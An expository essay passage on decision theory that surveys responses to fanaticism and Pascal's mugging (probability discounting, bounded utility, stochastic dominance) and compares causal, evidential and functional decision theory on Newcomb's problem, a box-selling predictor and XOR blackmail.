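Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives a newer argument that uses only finite numbers. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You can save the one person on the small island for certain, or try for the four people on the large one, with a one-in-three chance of saving them. Suppose you have lost the address book, so that each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Going to the small island gives each person a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. Trying for the large island gives each person 1/3 × 4/5, or 4/15. Trying for the large island is therefore better for each of them. Who lives where shouldn't matter, so it is still the better choice once you find the address book.

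In general, with *n* people on the small island, *m* on the large one and a probability *p* of getting through, everyone's chances are better with the large island whenever *p* × *m* is greater than *n*. If the chance of getting through is one in a billion, two billion people on the large island outweigh one on the small island. This is fanaticism about saving lives. The argument is harder to resist than the ticket argument, even for someone who likes to ignore small chances, because each person compares two chances of the same thing and doesn't have to weigh the size of a reward against its probability. The conclusion is still odd, since the boat will almost certainly save no one. Kowalczyk also acknowledges serious problems when the number of possible people is infinite.

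If these arguments succeed, an agent that gives up its wallet for a small enough chance of a large enough good has made a good bet and doesn't need protection. This conclusion applies better to Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens other people, than to Bostrom's. Monton argues that people should refuse long shots for their own benefit because they live only once, and Wilkinson grants that they seem to have good reason to do so. For moral choices, Wilkinson replies that many agents take long shots, so enough of them succeed to benefit the world as a whole. That requires a great many agents. If ten billion people each held the devil's last ticket, the chance that even one ticket worked would be about two in a trillion.

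A fanatic can still refuse a particular mugger. Fanaticism holds that, for a fixed probability, some payoff is large enough to justify the risk, but a mugger's credibility may fall as his promises grow. Kowalczyk adds that estimates of tiny probabilities have margins of error. Suppose an expert puts the chance that your donation will save 100 quadrillion lives at 1 in 80 quadrillion. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 9 in 400 quadrillion, you can expect to save between 0.25 and 2.25 lives, and you can reasonably doubt that donating is better than saving one life for sure. As with Arnauld's corrections, though, a large enough promise at the same odds would overcome the doubt.

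### Declining to calculate

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) proposes a fourth option that he thinks Beckstead and Thomas overlooked, which is to stop using formal decision theory when the values become huge. He regards the theory as a model that helps with some decisions, not as the standard of rationality. Physicists likewise use quantum mechanics and general relativity where each works, though they have not reconciled the two. People made rational choices for hundreds of thousands of years without any such theory, and many of its admirers admit that it fails for the St. Petersburg game. Schwitzgebel would disregard the theory when probabilities fall below some vague threshold, which he declines to specify.

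Richard Chappell, also a philosopher, objects in a comment under the post that the trilemma has nothing to do with formality. Anyone who would respond in some way to each of the devil's offers has dispositions that are reckless, timid or non-transitive, even if nobody writes them down. Schwitzgebel replies that he need not commit in advance. If a devil really made him such offers, so many of his beliefs about the world would collapse that he can't say now what would be reasonable. He also isn't sure that a person who lived for 10⁵⁰⁰ years would still be him.

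Chappell is right about the proof. Schwitzgebel's reply is still sensible for a human being, who will never meet the devil and can leave the question open. It may also describe what most people do when they dismiss Pascal's Wager without finding the flaw. The reply is less useful to an agent that acts on whatever its calculations recommend, because that agent needs to know when to stop calculating. If it stops when a probability falls below some threshold, it is timid.

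## An agent that ignores small chances or caps its utilities

Some philosophers accept that a cut-off makes them timid but think it is still better than paying muggers. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who maximize expected utility will sometimes ruin themselves and almost certainly get nothing in return. He thinks they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends a milder rule that permits but doesn't require a rational agent to ignore very improbable outcomes. He developed it for the Pasadena game, which is related to the St. Petersburg game but has an undefined expected value.

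The simplest version, which Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls naive discounting, works like this:

1. Choose a threshold.
2. For each option, drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, and scale up the other probabilities until they add up to 1 again.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected utility on the new probabilities.

Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. That is below Monton's own threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, so with that threshold Pascal ignores the reward, and handing over the wallet is worth −1 unit however many days the mugger promises. The rule also stops the trader in St. Petersburg tickets. Only the first 50 prizes are probable enough to count, so a ticket is worth about 50 units, and an agent that has won 64 units keeps them rather than trading them for another ticket.

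Better credences now help, because the mugger can no longer make up for a low credence by promising more. But he can still try to look more honest. If Pascal were ten times as trusting, his credence would be above Monton's threshold, and a large enough promise would persuade him to hand over his wallet.

The threshold is hard to set. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton lets each person choose a threshold, within reason.

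### Small risks that add up

Suppose an agent uses Buffon's threshold, and someone offers it a cent to run a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. It treats the risk as zero, so it accepts, however much it values its life. A maximizer might accept the same risk, but only for a payment that reflects how much it values its life. At ten offers a day, the discounting agent would run the risk 100,000 times in about 27 years, if it lived that long. Its chance of surviving them all is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37 percent, and it would earn at most $1,000.

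The agent can work this out before it takes the first cent. It would refuse the whole series if offered it as a package, because 63 percent is far above its threshold. Kosonen notes that Nicholas Smith and Monton answered a similar objection from Isaacs by saying that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. An agent that discounts over whole policies in this way refuses the first cent.

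Evaluating the policy as a whole also makes Pascal vulnerable to the mugger again. Over eighty years of daily muggings, his chance of ever being paid is three in a trillion, about 6,000 times Monton's threshold, so he must count the reward, and he pays the mugger. Six visits would be enough to bring the chance above the threshold. Buffon's threshold would still protect him, but it would also make him ignore many more real dangers.

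Small chances also add up across different agents. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. Suppose there are 100,000 operators, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance. If they all fire, the chance of saving the Earth is more than 99 percent. But each operator's chance is below Buffon's threshold, so nobody fires. The operators could agree to count one another's shots, but then whether an operator should fire would depend on how many others there are, and a lone operator with the same chance of saving the Earth should do nothing.

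### Vanishing lottery tickets

A threshold also makes choices depend on how the agent describes its situation. Take a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. If the agent lists a separate outcome for each ticket that could win, every outcome has a probability of one in a million. At Buffon's threshold, the agent ignores all of them and has no outcomes left to evaluate. If it lists only "my ticket wins" and "another ticket wins", it ignores only the first.

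Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as one if the agent values them equally. That works when all the losing tickets are equally worthless. But if ticket number *n* pays *n* cents, an agent given a random ticket faces a million outcomes of different value and again ignores them all. The agent could lower its threshold for this lottery, but that would not help with a dart that can land on any point of a board where every point has a different value, because the probability of hitting any given point is zero.

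Even when the description is settled, the agent can't tell some better options from worse ones. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that an agent that ignores improbable states becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk. An obvious repair is to use the ignored chances to break ties. The agent then takes a free ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars, but a one-cent difference in the outcomes it doesn't ignore would still outweigh that chance.

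Kosonen shows that tie-breaking isn't enough. In her example, the threshold is 3 percent and utility equals money:

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is at least as good as A in every state and better in state 2. But the chance of winning $100 is below the threshold for both options, so the agent drops that outcome. A then has a 50 percent chance of $10 out of a remaining 99 percent, worth about $5.05. B has a 49 percent chance of $10 out of a remaining 98 percent, worth $5.00. The agent chooses A because its value is higher, so a rule for breaking ties would not apply.

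An agent that ignores improbable states instead of improbable outcomes avoids this mistake. But if it groups the states afresh for each pair of options, according to what they pay, its preferences can run in a circle. Kosonen's example uses a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2 percent:

- A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise.
- B always pays $10.
- C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise.

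The agent prefers A to B because the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 percent, just enough to count. It prefers B to C because it ignores the number 1, which alone has a probability of only 1 percent. When it compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so it ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing. These preferences form a cycle, so a trader can charge the agent a fee for every swap.

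Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replaces the probability threshold with a test of abnormality. The agent may ignore a highly abnormal state, one that would need much more explanation than its absence. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery needs no special explanation, so the agent still counts every ticket. A drive to the shops that set off a nuclear war would need a great deal of explanation, so the agent may ignore the collision with a diplomat that Balfour's mugger brought up. The agent ignores the same states for every option, so if it breaks ties by expected utility, it never chooses an option like A in the first table.

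Lundgren and Stefánsson object that this would let people ignore deadly dangers, such as high levels of radon in building materials. Martin Smith replies that high levels are rare but not abnormal in his sense, unless the materials have already passed thorough tests. That is a good answer about radon, but it suggests that his test does little against honest gambles with a tiny chance of a large prize. A long run of heads from a fair coin arguably needs no more explanation than any other sequence, so the St. Petersburg ticket would keep its infinite value. His theory also permits an agent to decide by ordinary expected utility, so Pascal may either refuse the mugger or pay him.

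### Paying a trader to stay away

The most robust version of probability discounting may be what Kosonen calls tail discounting. The agent orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a slice of probability as large as the threshold at each end, and calculates with the rest. It now ignores only the extremes of a lottery with a million different prizes, and it correctly chooses B over A in the first table. Tail discounting also protects Pascal from the mugger, unless he already has a fair chance of something as good as the promised reward, because then the reward isn't in the tail.

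But an agent that cuts off tails can be the victim of a money pump. Kosonen adapts one from Johan Gustafsson, the philosopher who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose that the threshold is 1 percent and that the agent holds a contract with these terms:

- With a probability of 98 percent, it receives $1.
- Otherwise, a fair coin decides whether it gains $1 or loses $1,000,000.

The loss has an overall probability of 1 percent, so the agent ignores it. It also ignores the top 1 percent of the probability. Only outcomes of $1 remain, so the agent values the contract at $1.

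A trader says that if the coin toss is about to happen, he will offer to cancel it, which would leave the agent with nothing gained and nothing lost. He adds that for half a cent, paid now, he will stay away. The agent looks ahead:

1. If the coin toss is about to happen, the chance of losing a million dollars will be one half, far above the threshold. The agent will prefer nothing to the toss and will accept the cancellation.
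2. So if it doesn't pay now, it really has a 98 percent chance of $1 and a 2 percent chance of nothing. After cutting 1 percent off each end, it values this at 97/98 of a dollar, or about 99 cents.
3. If it pays now, it keeps the original contract and loses half a cent. It values this at 99.5 cents.

The agent pays. If it had refused both of the trader's offers, it would have had the same contract and half a cent more, whatever happened, so it has taken a certain loss by its own standards. From an ordinary point of view, the deal is even worse, because the agent paid the trader to leave it in a coin toss for a million dollars. Without discounting, the contract is worth about minus $10,000.

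Better credences would not help, since the agent already knows every probability. It pays the trader to stay away because it looks ahead. An agent that never looked ahead would see no reason to pay, and would later accept the cancellation.

Kosonen points out that the reply about evaluating similar choices together doesn't apply here. Another defence is resolute choice, in which the agent picks the best plan at the start and follows it as long as nothing unexpected happens. The best plan by its own standard is to refuse both offers, so a resolute agent keeps its half cent. But if the coin toss comes up, it must go through with an even chance of losing a million dollars for an even chance of gaining one. It would have to do this however large the loss was, because the initial calculation leaves out the loss. Kosonen thinks that combining discounting with resolute choice leads to untenable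 results, and this is clearly one of them.

A more refined threshold may not help either. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences. He holds that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid the dilemma.

### A ceiling on utility

An agent with bounded utility can maximize expected utility in the ordinary way and count every probability. What changes is how much the outcomes are worth to it. For example, let the utility of *x* happy days be:

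*u*(*x*) = 1,000,000 × *x* / (*x* + 1,000,000)

One day is worth almost exactly 1 unit, a million days are worth 500,000, and no number of days is worth more than a million. The mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days are therefore worth just under a million units. Pascal's credence is one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth about a ten-billionth of a unit, compared with 1 for the wallet. Promising more days would make almost no difference, so to get the wallet the mugger would need to raise Pascal's credence to about one in a million.

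The ceiling has to be low enough to make Pascal refuse. If he replaced both millions in the formula with 100 quadrillion, the mugger's offer would be worth about 9 units and he would pay. A suitable ceiling also blocks the St. Petersburg schemes. The agent still satisfies independence, so the trader with the half-cent offer can't exploit it. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply a ceiling, which makes bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory.

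The drawback becomes clear when an agent already has a lot. Someone with 99 million happy days ahead has 990,000 units. If they are offered a 98 percent chance of a googol days and a 2 percent chance of none, the formula values the offer at 980,000 units at most, so they refuse. As with the deathbed tickets, this is easier to defend when the days are one's own than when the numbers represent other people's lives.

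Kosonen describes an even stranger result, which comes from Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose the formula applies to the total number of happy lives in history, and the agent is unsure how good the past was. With a probability of 90 percent, the past was worth a billion happy lives, and with a probability of 10 percent it was worth nothing. The agent can choose between two projects:

| | Good past (90%) | Worthless past (10%) | Expected gain in utility |
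|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | A googol happy lives | Nothing | About 899 |
| Project 2 | Nothing | 10,000 happy lives | About 990 |

After a good past, the total is so close to the ceiling that a googol more lives would add only about 999 units. The agent therefore chooses a 10 percent chance of 10,000 lives over a 90 percent chance of a googol.

A ceiling on the value of total well-being can also make an agent choose what is worse for everyone. Suppose a million people can each have 1 unit of well-being for certain, or a single coin toss can decide whether they all get 3 units or nothing. The toss gives each person 1.5 units on average. Under the formula, though, the certain total is worth 500,000 and the toss only 375,000, so the agent picks the certain total. If each person prefers the higher average, everyone would reject that choice. Kosonen proves a general result of this kind for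 theories with such a ceiling.

An agent that gives some credence to a moral theory without a ceiling may lose the protection, because the unbounded theory can dominate the weighted sum. Szabo, Such and colleagues propose other ways to combine theories in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023). In their example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. Its utilitarian theory, with a credence of 99 percent, rates the left room at −1 and the right at −2. A theory of absolute duties, with a credence of 1 percent, rates them at −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted averages are about −101 and −12, so the robot goes right because of a theory it hardly believes. If it uses the weighted median of the ratings instead, it goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that the median is not fanatical. But with only two theories, the median ignores the less credible one, even if that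 theory has a credence of 49 percent and rates an option as catastrophic.

### Requiring only that agents avoid dominated options

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, would ask less of a rational agent. It need not maximize expected utility, but it must not choose an option that another option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if:

- for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and
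- for some level of value, it has a higher chance.

A bet that pays $20 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates one that pays $10 if the coin lands heads, even though the first bet pays less on heads.

This requirement looks far too weak. An agent might have to choose between saving one person for certain and taking a 50 percent chance of saving three. Neither option dominates the other, because the sure rescue has a better chance of saving at least one person, while the gamble has a better chance of saving at least three.

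Tarsney relies on the same effect as the Indus Valley argument. An agent that cares about all the value in the world is uncertain how much already exists, and Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. Once the agent adds this uncertain amount to the value of each option, one option may dominate the other.

A worked case shows how. Suppose the background value follows a symmetrical curve that falls off exponentially on both sides (a Laplace distribution), and let *b* be its average distance from the middle. A gamble with a chance *p* of gaining *V*, and otherwise nothing, then dominates a smaller sure gain of *v* exactly when:

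*p* × (1 − e^(−*V*/*b*)) ≥ 1 − e^(−*v*/*b*)

If *V* and *v* are small compared with *b*, this is almost the same as *p* × *V* ≥ *v*, which is the ordinary expected-value comparison. But the bracket on the left can never be greater than 1, however large *V* is. So the gamble can't dominate if *p* is less than about *v*/*b*. With *b* equal to a billion lives, the results for gambles against saving one person are:

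| Gamble | Expected lives saved | Must the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 chance of saving 3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 million chance of saving a billion | 10 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 billion chance of saving any number | No limit | No |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving any number | No limit | No |

Tarsney proves more generally that an option with a higher expected value will dominate if there is enough background uncertainty. Dominance is harder to achieve when the option's advantage depends on smaller chances of more extreme payoffs. The agent therefore has to take ordinary good bets but may refuse the mugger without using an arbitrary threshold.

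How well this works depends on how uncertain the agent is. If *b* were 100 quadrillion, paying Bostrom's mugger would dominate keeping the wallet. A selfish Pascal is far less uncertain than that about how many happy days he has left, but an agent that counts all the value in the universe might be that uncertain.

Learning more can release the agent from an obligation. If it learned enough about the rest of the world for *b* to fall to 2 lives, it would no longer have to prefer a 50 percent chance of saving three people to saving one. Tarsney defends the idea that background uncertainty can affect what an agent ought to do, though he admits it seems implausible at first.

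The proposal also leaves an agent free to pay the mugger, which can cost it money. Suppose it holds a sure gain plus a cent, and neither this nor some long shot dominates the other. It may swap what it holds for the long shot, then swap the long shot for the same sure gain without the cent. The rule permits each swap, but together they leave the agent a cent poorer for certain. To avoid this, it has to remember what it has already given up.

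Alexander claims that patches mostly open loopholes elsewhere. This is right about ignoring small chances, since each repair of the threshold exposes the agent to a new bad bet or a new trader. It is less accurate about capping utilities. An agent with bounded utility may turn down enormous goods, but no trader can lead it to a certain loss through a finite series of trades it foresees.

| Rule | Bostrom's mugger | St. Petersburg ticket exchange | Main cost |
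|---|---|---|---|
| Drop improbable outcomes | Refuses if its credence is below the threshold | Avoids the certain loss | Risks its life for a cent, again and again |
| Drop them over whole policies | At Monton's threshold, pays if it expects six or more visits | Avoids the certain loss | Whether to act depends on how many others face the same choice |
| Ignore abnormal states | May refuse or pay | Probably still exposed | May ignore some extreme dangers |
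| Cut off both tails | Refuses if the reward is in the tail | Avoids the certain loss | Pays to keep a contract that it could have kept for free |
| Cut off both tails and stick to plans | Refuses if the reward is in the tail | Avoids the certain loss | Goes through with ruinous gambles |
| Cap utility | Refuses if the ceiling is low enough | Avoids the certain loss | Turns down almost certain, enormous gains |
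| Avoid only dominated options | May refuse, unless background uncertainty is vast | May decline | May also pay, and can lose money through permitted swaps |

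## A seller and a blackmailer who can predict the agent

A low enough upper bound on utility protects an agent from Bostrom's mugger, who relies on the size of his promise. It doesn't protect the agent from someone who deals in ordinary sums and can predict what the agent will do. Such a person can profit by selling boxes for a dollar each, or by sending a letter about termites, even if the agent knows all the rules and odds.

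These schemes exploit an ambiguity in the formula for expected utility. The formula uses the agent's credence that an option will lead to each outcome. That credence could be how likely the outcome is, given the evidence that the agent chooses the option, or how likely the option is to cause the outcome. The two nearly always agree, but they can differ when somebody has already predicted the choice.

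### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, add some figures. An agent finds a transparent box, A, with $1,000 in it, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, whose past predictions were right 99 percent of the time, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already gone, and the contents can't change. Counting dollars as utility, the agent's possible gains are:

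| | Agent takes only box B | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected it to take only box B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor expected it to take both | $0 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good the news of choosing them would be. Taking only box B would be strong evidence that the predictor had filled it:

Only box B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

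Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box B and almost always leaves with a million.

Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would cause. Taking box A as well can't make money disappear from box B, so the agent uses the same credence *p* that box B is full for both options:

Only box B: *p* × 1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

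Taking both comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is. A causal decision theorist does so and typically leaves with $1,000.

These agents need not disagree about any fact. The causal decision theorist may be almost sure that box B is empty, and may know that people who leave box A behind nearly always get rich. More evidence about the predictor wouldn't change its choice, because its comparison of the options doesn't depend on *p*. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the predictor need not be much better than random if the stakes are high enough. With these sums, an evidential decision theorist leaves box A behind if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

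Critics of causal decision theory point out that its followers end up poorer. The philosopher James Joyce replies that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person can only make the best of boxes that are already filled. A problem can be designed to reward a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that always choose the alphabetically first option. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds to what an agent will do, not to how it decides.

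This dispute is still open, but nobody is exploiting the causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem. It leaves $1,000 richer, and since it expects box B to be empty, it wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who makes a profit. She offers box 1 and box 2 at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75 percent chance of being right, and the buyer cannot choose at random.

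| Seller's prediction | Box 1 contains | Box 2 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes box 1 | Nothing | $3 |
| Buyer takes box 2 | $3 | Nothing |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

A causal decision theorist reasons that its choice can't affect which row of the table is true. Let its credences in the three rows be *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀, which add up to 1. Then:

Credence that box 1 contains money: *p*₂ + *p*₀

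Credence that box 2 contains money: *p*₁ + *p*₀

These two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Whatever the buyer believes about the seller's prediction, it must therefore value at least one box at $1.50 (half of $3) or more. Because the price is only $1, it buys.

Whichever box it buys, there is a 75 percent chance that the seller predicted that choice and left the box empty. She pays out 0.25 × $3, or 75 cents, on average, and keeps 25 cents of each dollar. An evidential decision theorist does the same calculation before buying and declines the offer.

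The causal decision theorist can do the same calculation. As soon as it pays, it agrees with the seller that its box is worth 75 cents, and it could have predicted this before paying.

Deliberating longer doesn't help the agent. If it notices that it is leaning towards one box, it should suspect that the seller predicted this, which makes the other box look better. As Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Joyce would have such an agent keep revising its credences in light of its leanings until it is indifferent. Here that happens when it thinks it is equally likely to buy either box. Each box then looks worth at least $1.50, so it still buys one.

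The seller can profit even if her predictions are right less than 75 percent of the time. A causal decision theorist always buys one of the boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. If she is right 51 percent of the time, she can put in $2.02 instead of $3. The buyer will value at least one box at $1.01 or more, while she pays out just under 99 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people. A buyer that is a computer program would be even easier to predict if the seller had its source code.

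### Paying to avoid the offer

A buyer that loses 25 cents on average may still get lucky and find $3, so Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that if it pays her 20 cents, she won't offer them. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

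A causal decision theorist knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday. It treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects a loss of 25 cents, as an outside observer would. It therefore pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid the purchase, although it could have refused on both days and lost nothing. The agent itself can see that this is a certain loss, much like the half-unit fee that the trader in St. Petersburg tickets took to stay away.

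An agent that followed evidential decision theory on Monday would also pay the 20 cents if it knew that it would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday, so it is too simple to blame Monday's calculation.

A causal decision theorist might reply that an agent's point of view often changes over time. Before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction, the agent would pay to bind itself to taking only box B, because that would cause her to fill the box. Afterwards it takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation for Newcomb's problem, where the agent loses its causal influence when the prediction is made. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. Its view of the purchase changes only because the purchase has become its present choice.

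### Coins, second thoughts and vague credences

The buyer could try to be unpredictable. If it chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, it would find $3 half the time and make 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory gives it no reason to prefer tossing the coin. A toss is a mixture of buying box 1 and buying box 2, so it can't look better than the better of the two. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she saw one. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so the causal decision theorist would go back to choosing a box predictably.

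The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised an example in which refusing to randomize is fatal. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and he will be waiting there. He is never wrong about your choices, but for $1 you can buy a coin that he can't predict and let it choose the city. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sets the value of surviving at $1,000. With the coin you have an even chance of surviving, and without it you are certain to die. But as the blog post *Dicing with death* explains, if you are undecided and think Death is equally likely to be in either city, your chance of surviving in each is 50 percent according to causal decision theory. Under that theory, the expected value is $500 for going to either city and $499 for buying the coin, so you don't buy the coin, and you die.

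Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be *ratifiable*, which means that it still looks best once the agent knows what it will choose. This doesn't help the buyer, because none of its three options is ratifiable. If it knows that it will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If it knows that it will buy neither, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better. Choosing a box by tossing a fair coin whose outcome the seller can't predict would be ratifiable, unless she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss.

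Another modification tells the agent to follow the policy it would have bound itself to before its first choice. On Monday, a policy of refusing everything is better than paying 20 cents, so the agent keeps its money. But if the seller skips the Monday visit, the agent has no earlier choice to look back to, and it buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe an odd side effect. If the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday, it takes only box B, because it would have committed itself to that on Thursday. If it had no decision to make about the peppermint, it would take both boxes.

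The buyer might also lack such definite credences about the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that it could consider several sets of credences at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If it judges each purchase by the least favourable set, it expects to lose money on either box and buys neither. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, since doing so is $1,000 better on any credences. This seems the most promising repair for keeping the core of causal decision theory. But it depends on the buyer being uncertain which credences to hold and handling that uncertainty pessimistically, so the seller could exploit again a buyer that found grounds for a single set.

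A bolder proposal changes what the agent believes about itself. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the contents of the boxes. It might then leave box A behind for purely causal reasons. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how far beliefs of this kind can take a causal decision theorist. Many of its results assume that the rest of the world responds smoothly to small changes in the agent's policy. Without that assumption, there is a decision problem in which they can't lead the agent to the best policy, as long as the agent's beliefs meet two modest conditions:

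- It gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and thinks that its own choice makes the copy's matching choice more likely.
- It gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

So even a well-chosen set of beliefs can't always make up for the decision rule.

### The termite letter

Evidential decision theorists refuse the boxes, but a predictor can take their money in another way. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, who is known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a certain letter. The letter says that she has sent it because exactly one of these statements is true:

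- There are no termites, and you are going to pay me $1,000.
- There are termites, and you are not going to pay me.

Decision theorists call this XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that it isn't blackmail in the normal sense. He has a point, since the predictor doesn't threaten to do anything and didn't put the termites there.

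Suppose the chance of termites is 1 percent and the predictor is never wrong. The agent's policy then determines when the letter arrives:

| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No termites (99%) | Letter arrives, costs $1,000 | No letter, costs nothing |
| Termites (1%) | No letter, costs $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, costs $1,000,000 |

Average cost of paying: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

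Average cost of refusing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Paying does nothing about termites, so the policy of paying just adds $990 to the average bill.

An evidential decision theorist pays anyway. Once it has the letter, it treats its choice as evidence about the house. If it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, but if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist refuses because paying can't change whether the house has termites.

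The agent would pay any demand below a million dollars, however unlikely termites were at the start. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a trading program believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the program sends a similar message asking for $100 million. On average, a policy of refusing costs $600,000 and a policy of paying costs $100.2 million, because a program that pays does so in the 99.6 percent of cases where there is no scandal.

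The blackmail can work even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the termite predictor is right only 75 percent of the time about whether the agent will pay, and uses her prediction to decide whether to send the letter. After receiving it, the agent should put the chance of termites at about 0.3 percent if it pays and 2.9 percent if it refuses. That is a difference of about $26,000 in expected damage, so an evidential decision theorist still sends the $1,000.

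Defenders of evidential decision theory can answer some similar cases. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. It seems that an evidential decision theorist should avoid smoking, because smoking would be evidence of cancer. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied, in what is known as the tickle defence, that people who feel the urge to smoke already have that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence fails in the case of the letter, because an evidential agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays. Learning about its own urges can't break the connection between paying and having no termites, because the predictor created that connection when she decided whether to send the letter.

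Whether this is a loss by the agent's own standards depends on when the agent judges it. Before any letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist agrees that refusing is the better policy and would pay up to $990 to bind itself to refusing. Once the letter arrives, it prefers to pay the blackmailer.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, a rule that refuses both the boxes and the letter. It treats an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and goals and returns an action. The agent asks which output would have the best results, wherever the function or an accurate model of it is at work. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, an agent's choice and a good prediction of it tend to match. Yudkowsky and Soares call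 this relation *subjunctive dependence*.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent imagines its function returning "take both boxes" and realizes that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left box B empty. So it takes only box B. For the boxes at a dollar each, it imagines its function returning "buy box 1". The seller would have foreseen this three times in four, so the purchase would lose 25 cents on average. Buying box 2 would lose the same amount, so the agent buys neither. On Monday it sees no reason to pay 20 cents to avoid an offer that it will refuse.

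The agent reasons that its decision function affects whether the predictor sends the termite letter, but not whether the house has termites. It therefore compares an expected loss of $10,990 under a policy of paying with $10,000 under a policy of refusing, and refuses.

| | Newcomb's problem | Boxes at a dollar each | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Buys one | Refuses |
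| Evidential | Takes only box B | Buys neither | Pays |
| Functional | Takes only box B | Buys neither | Refuses |

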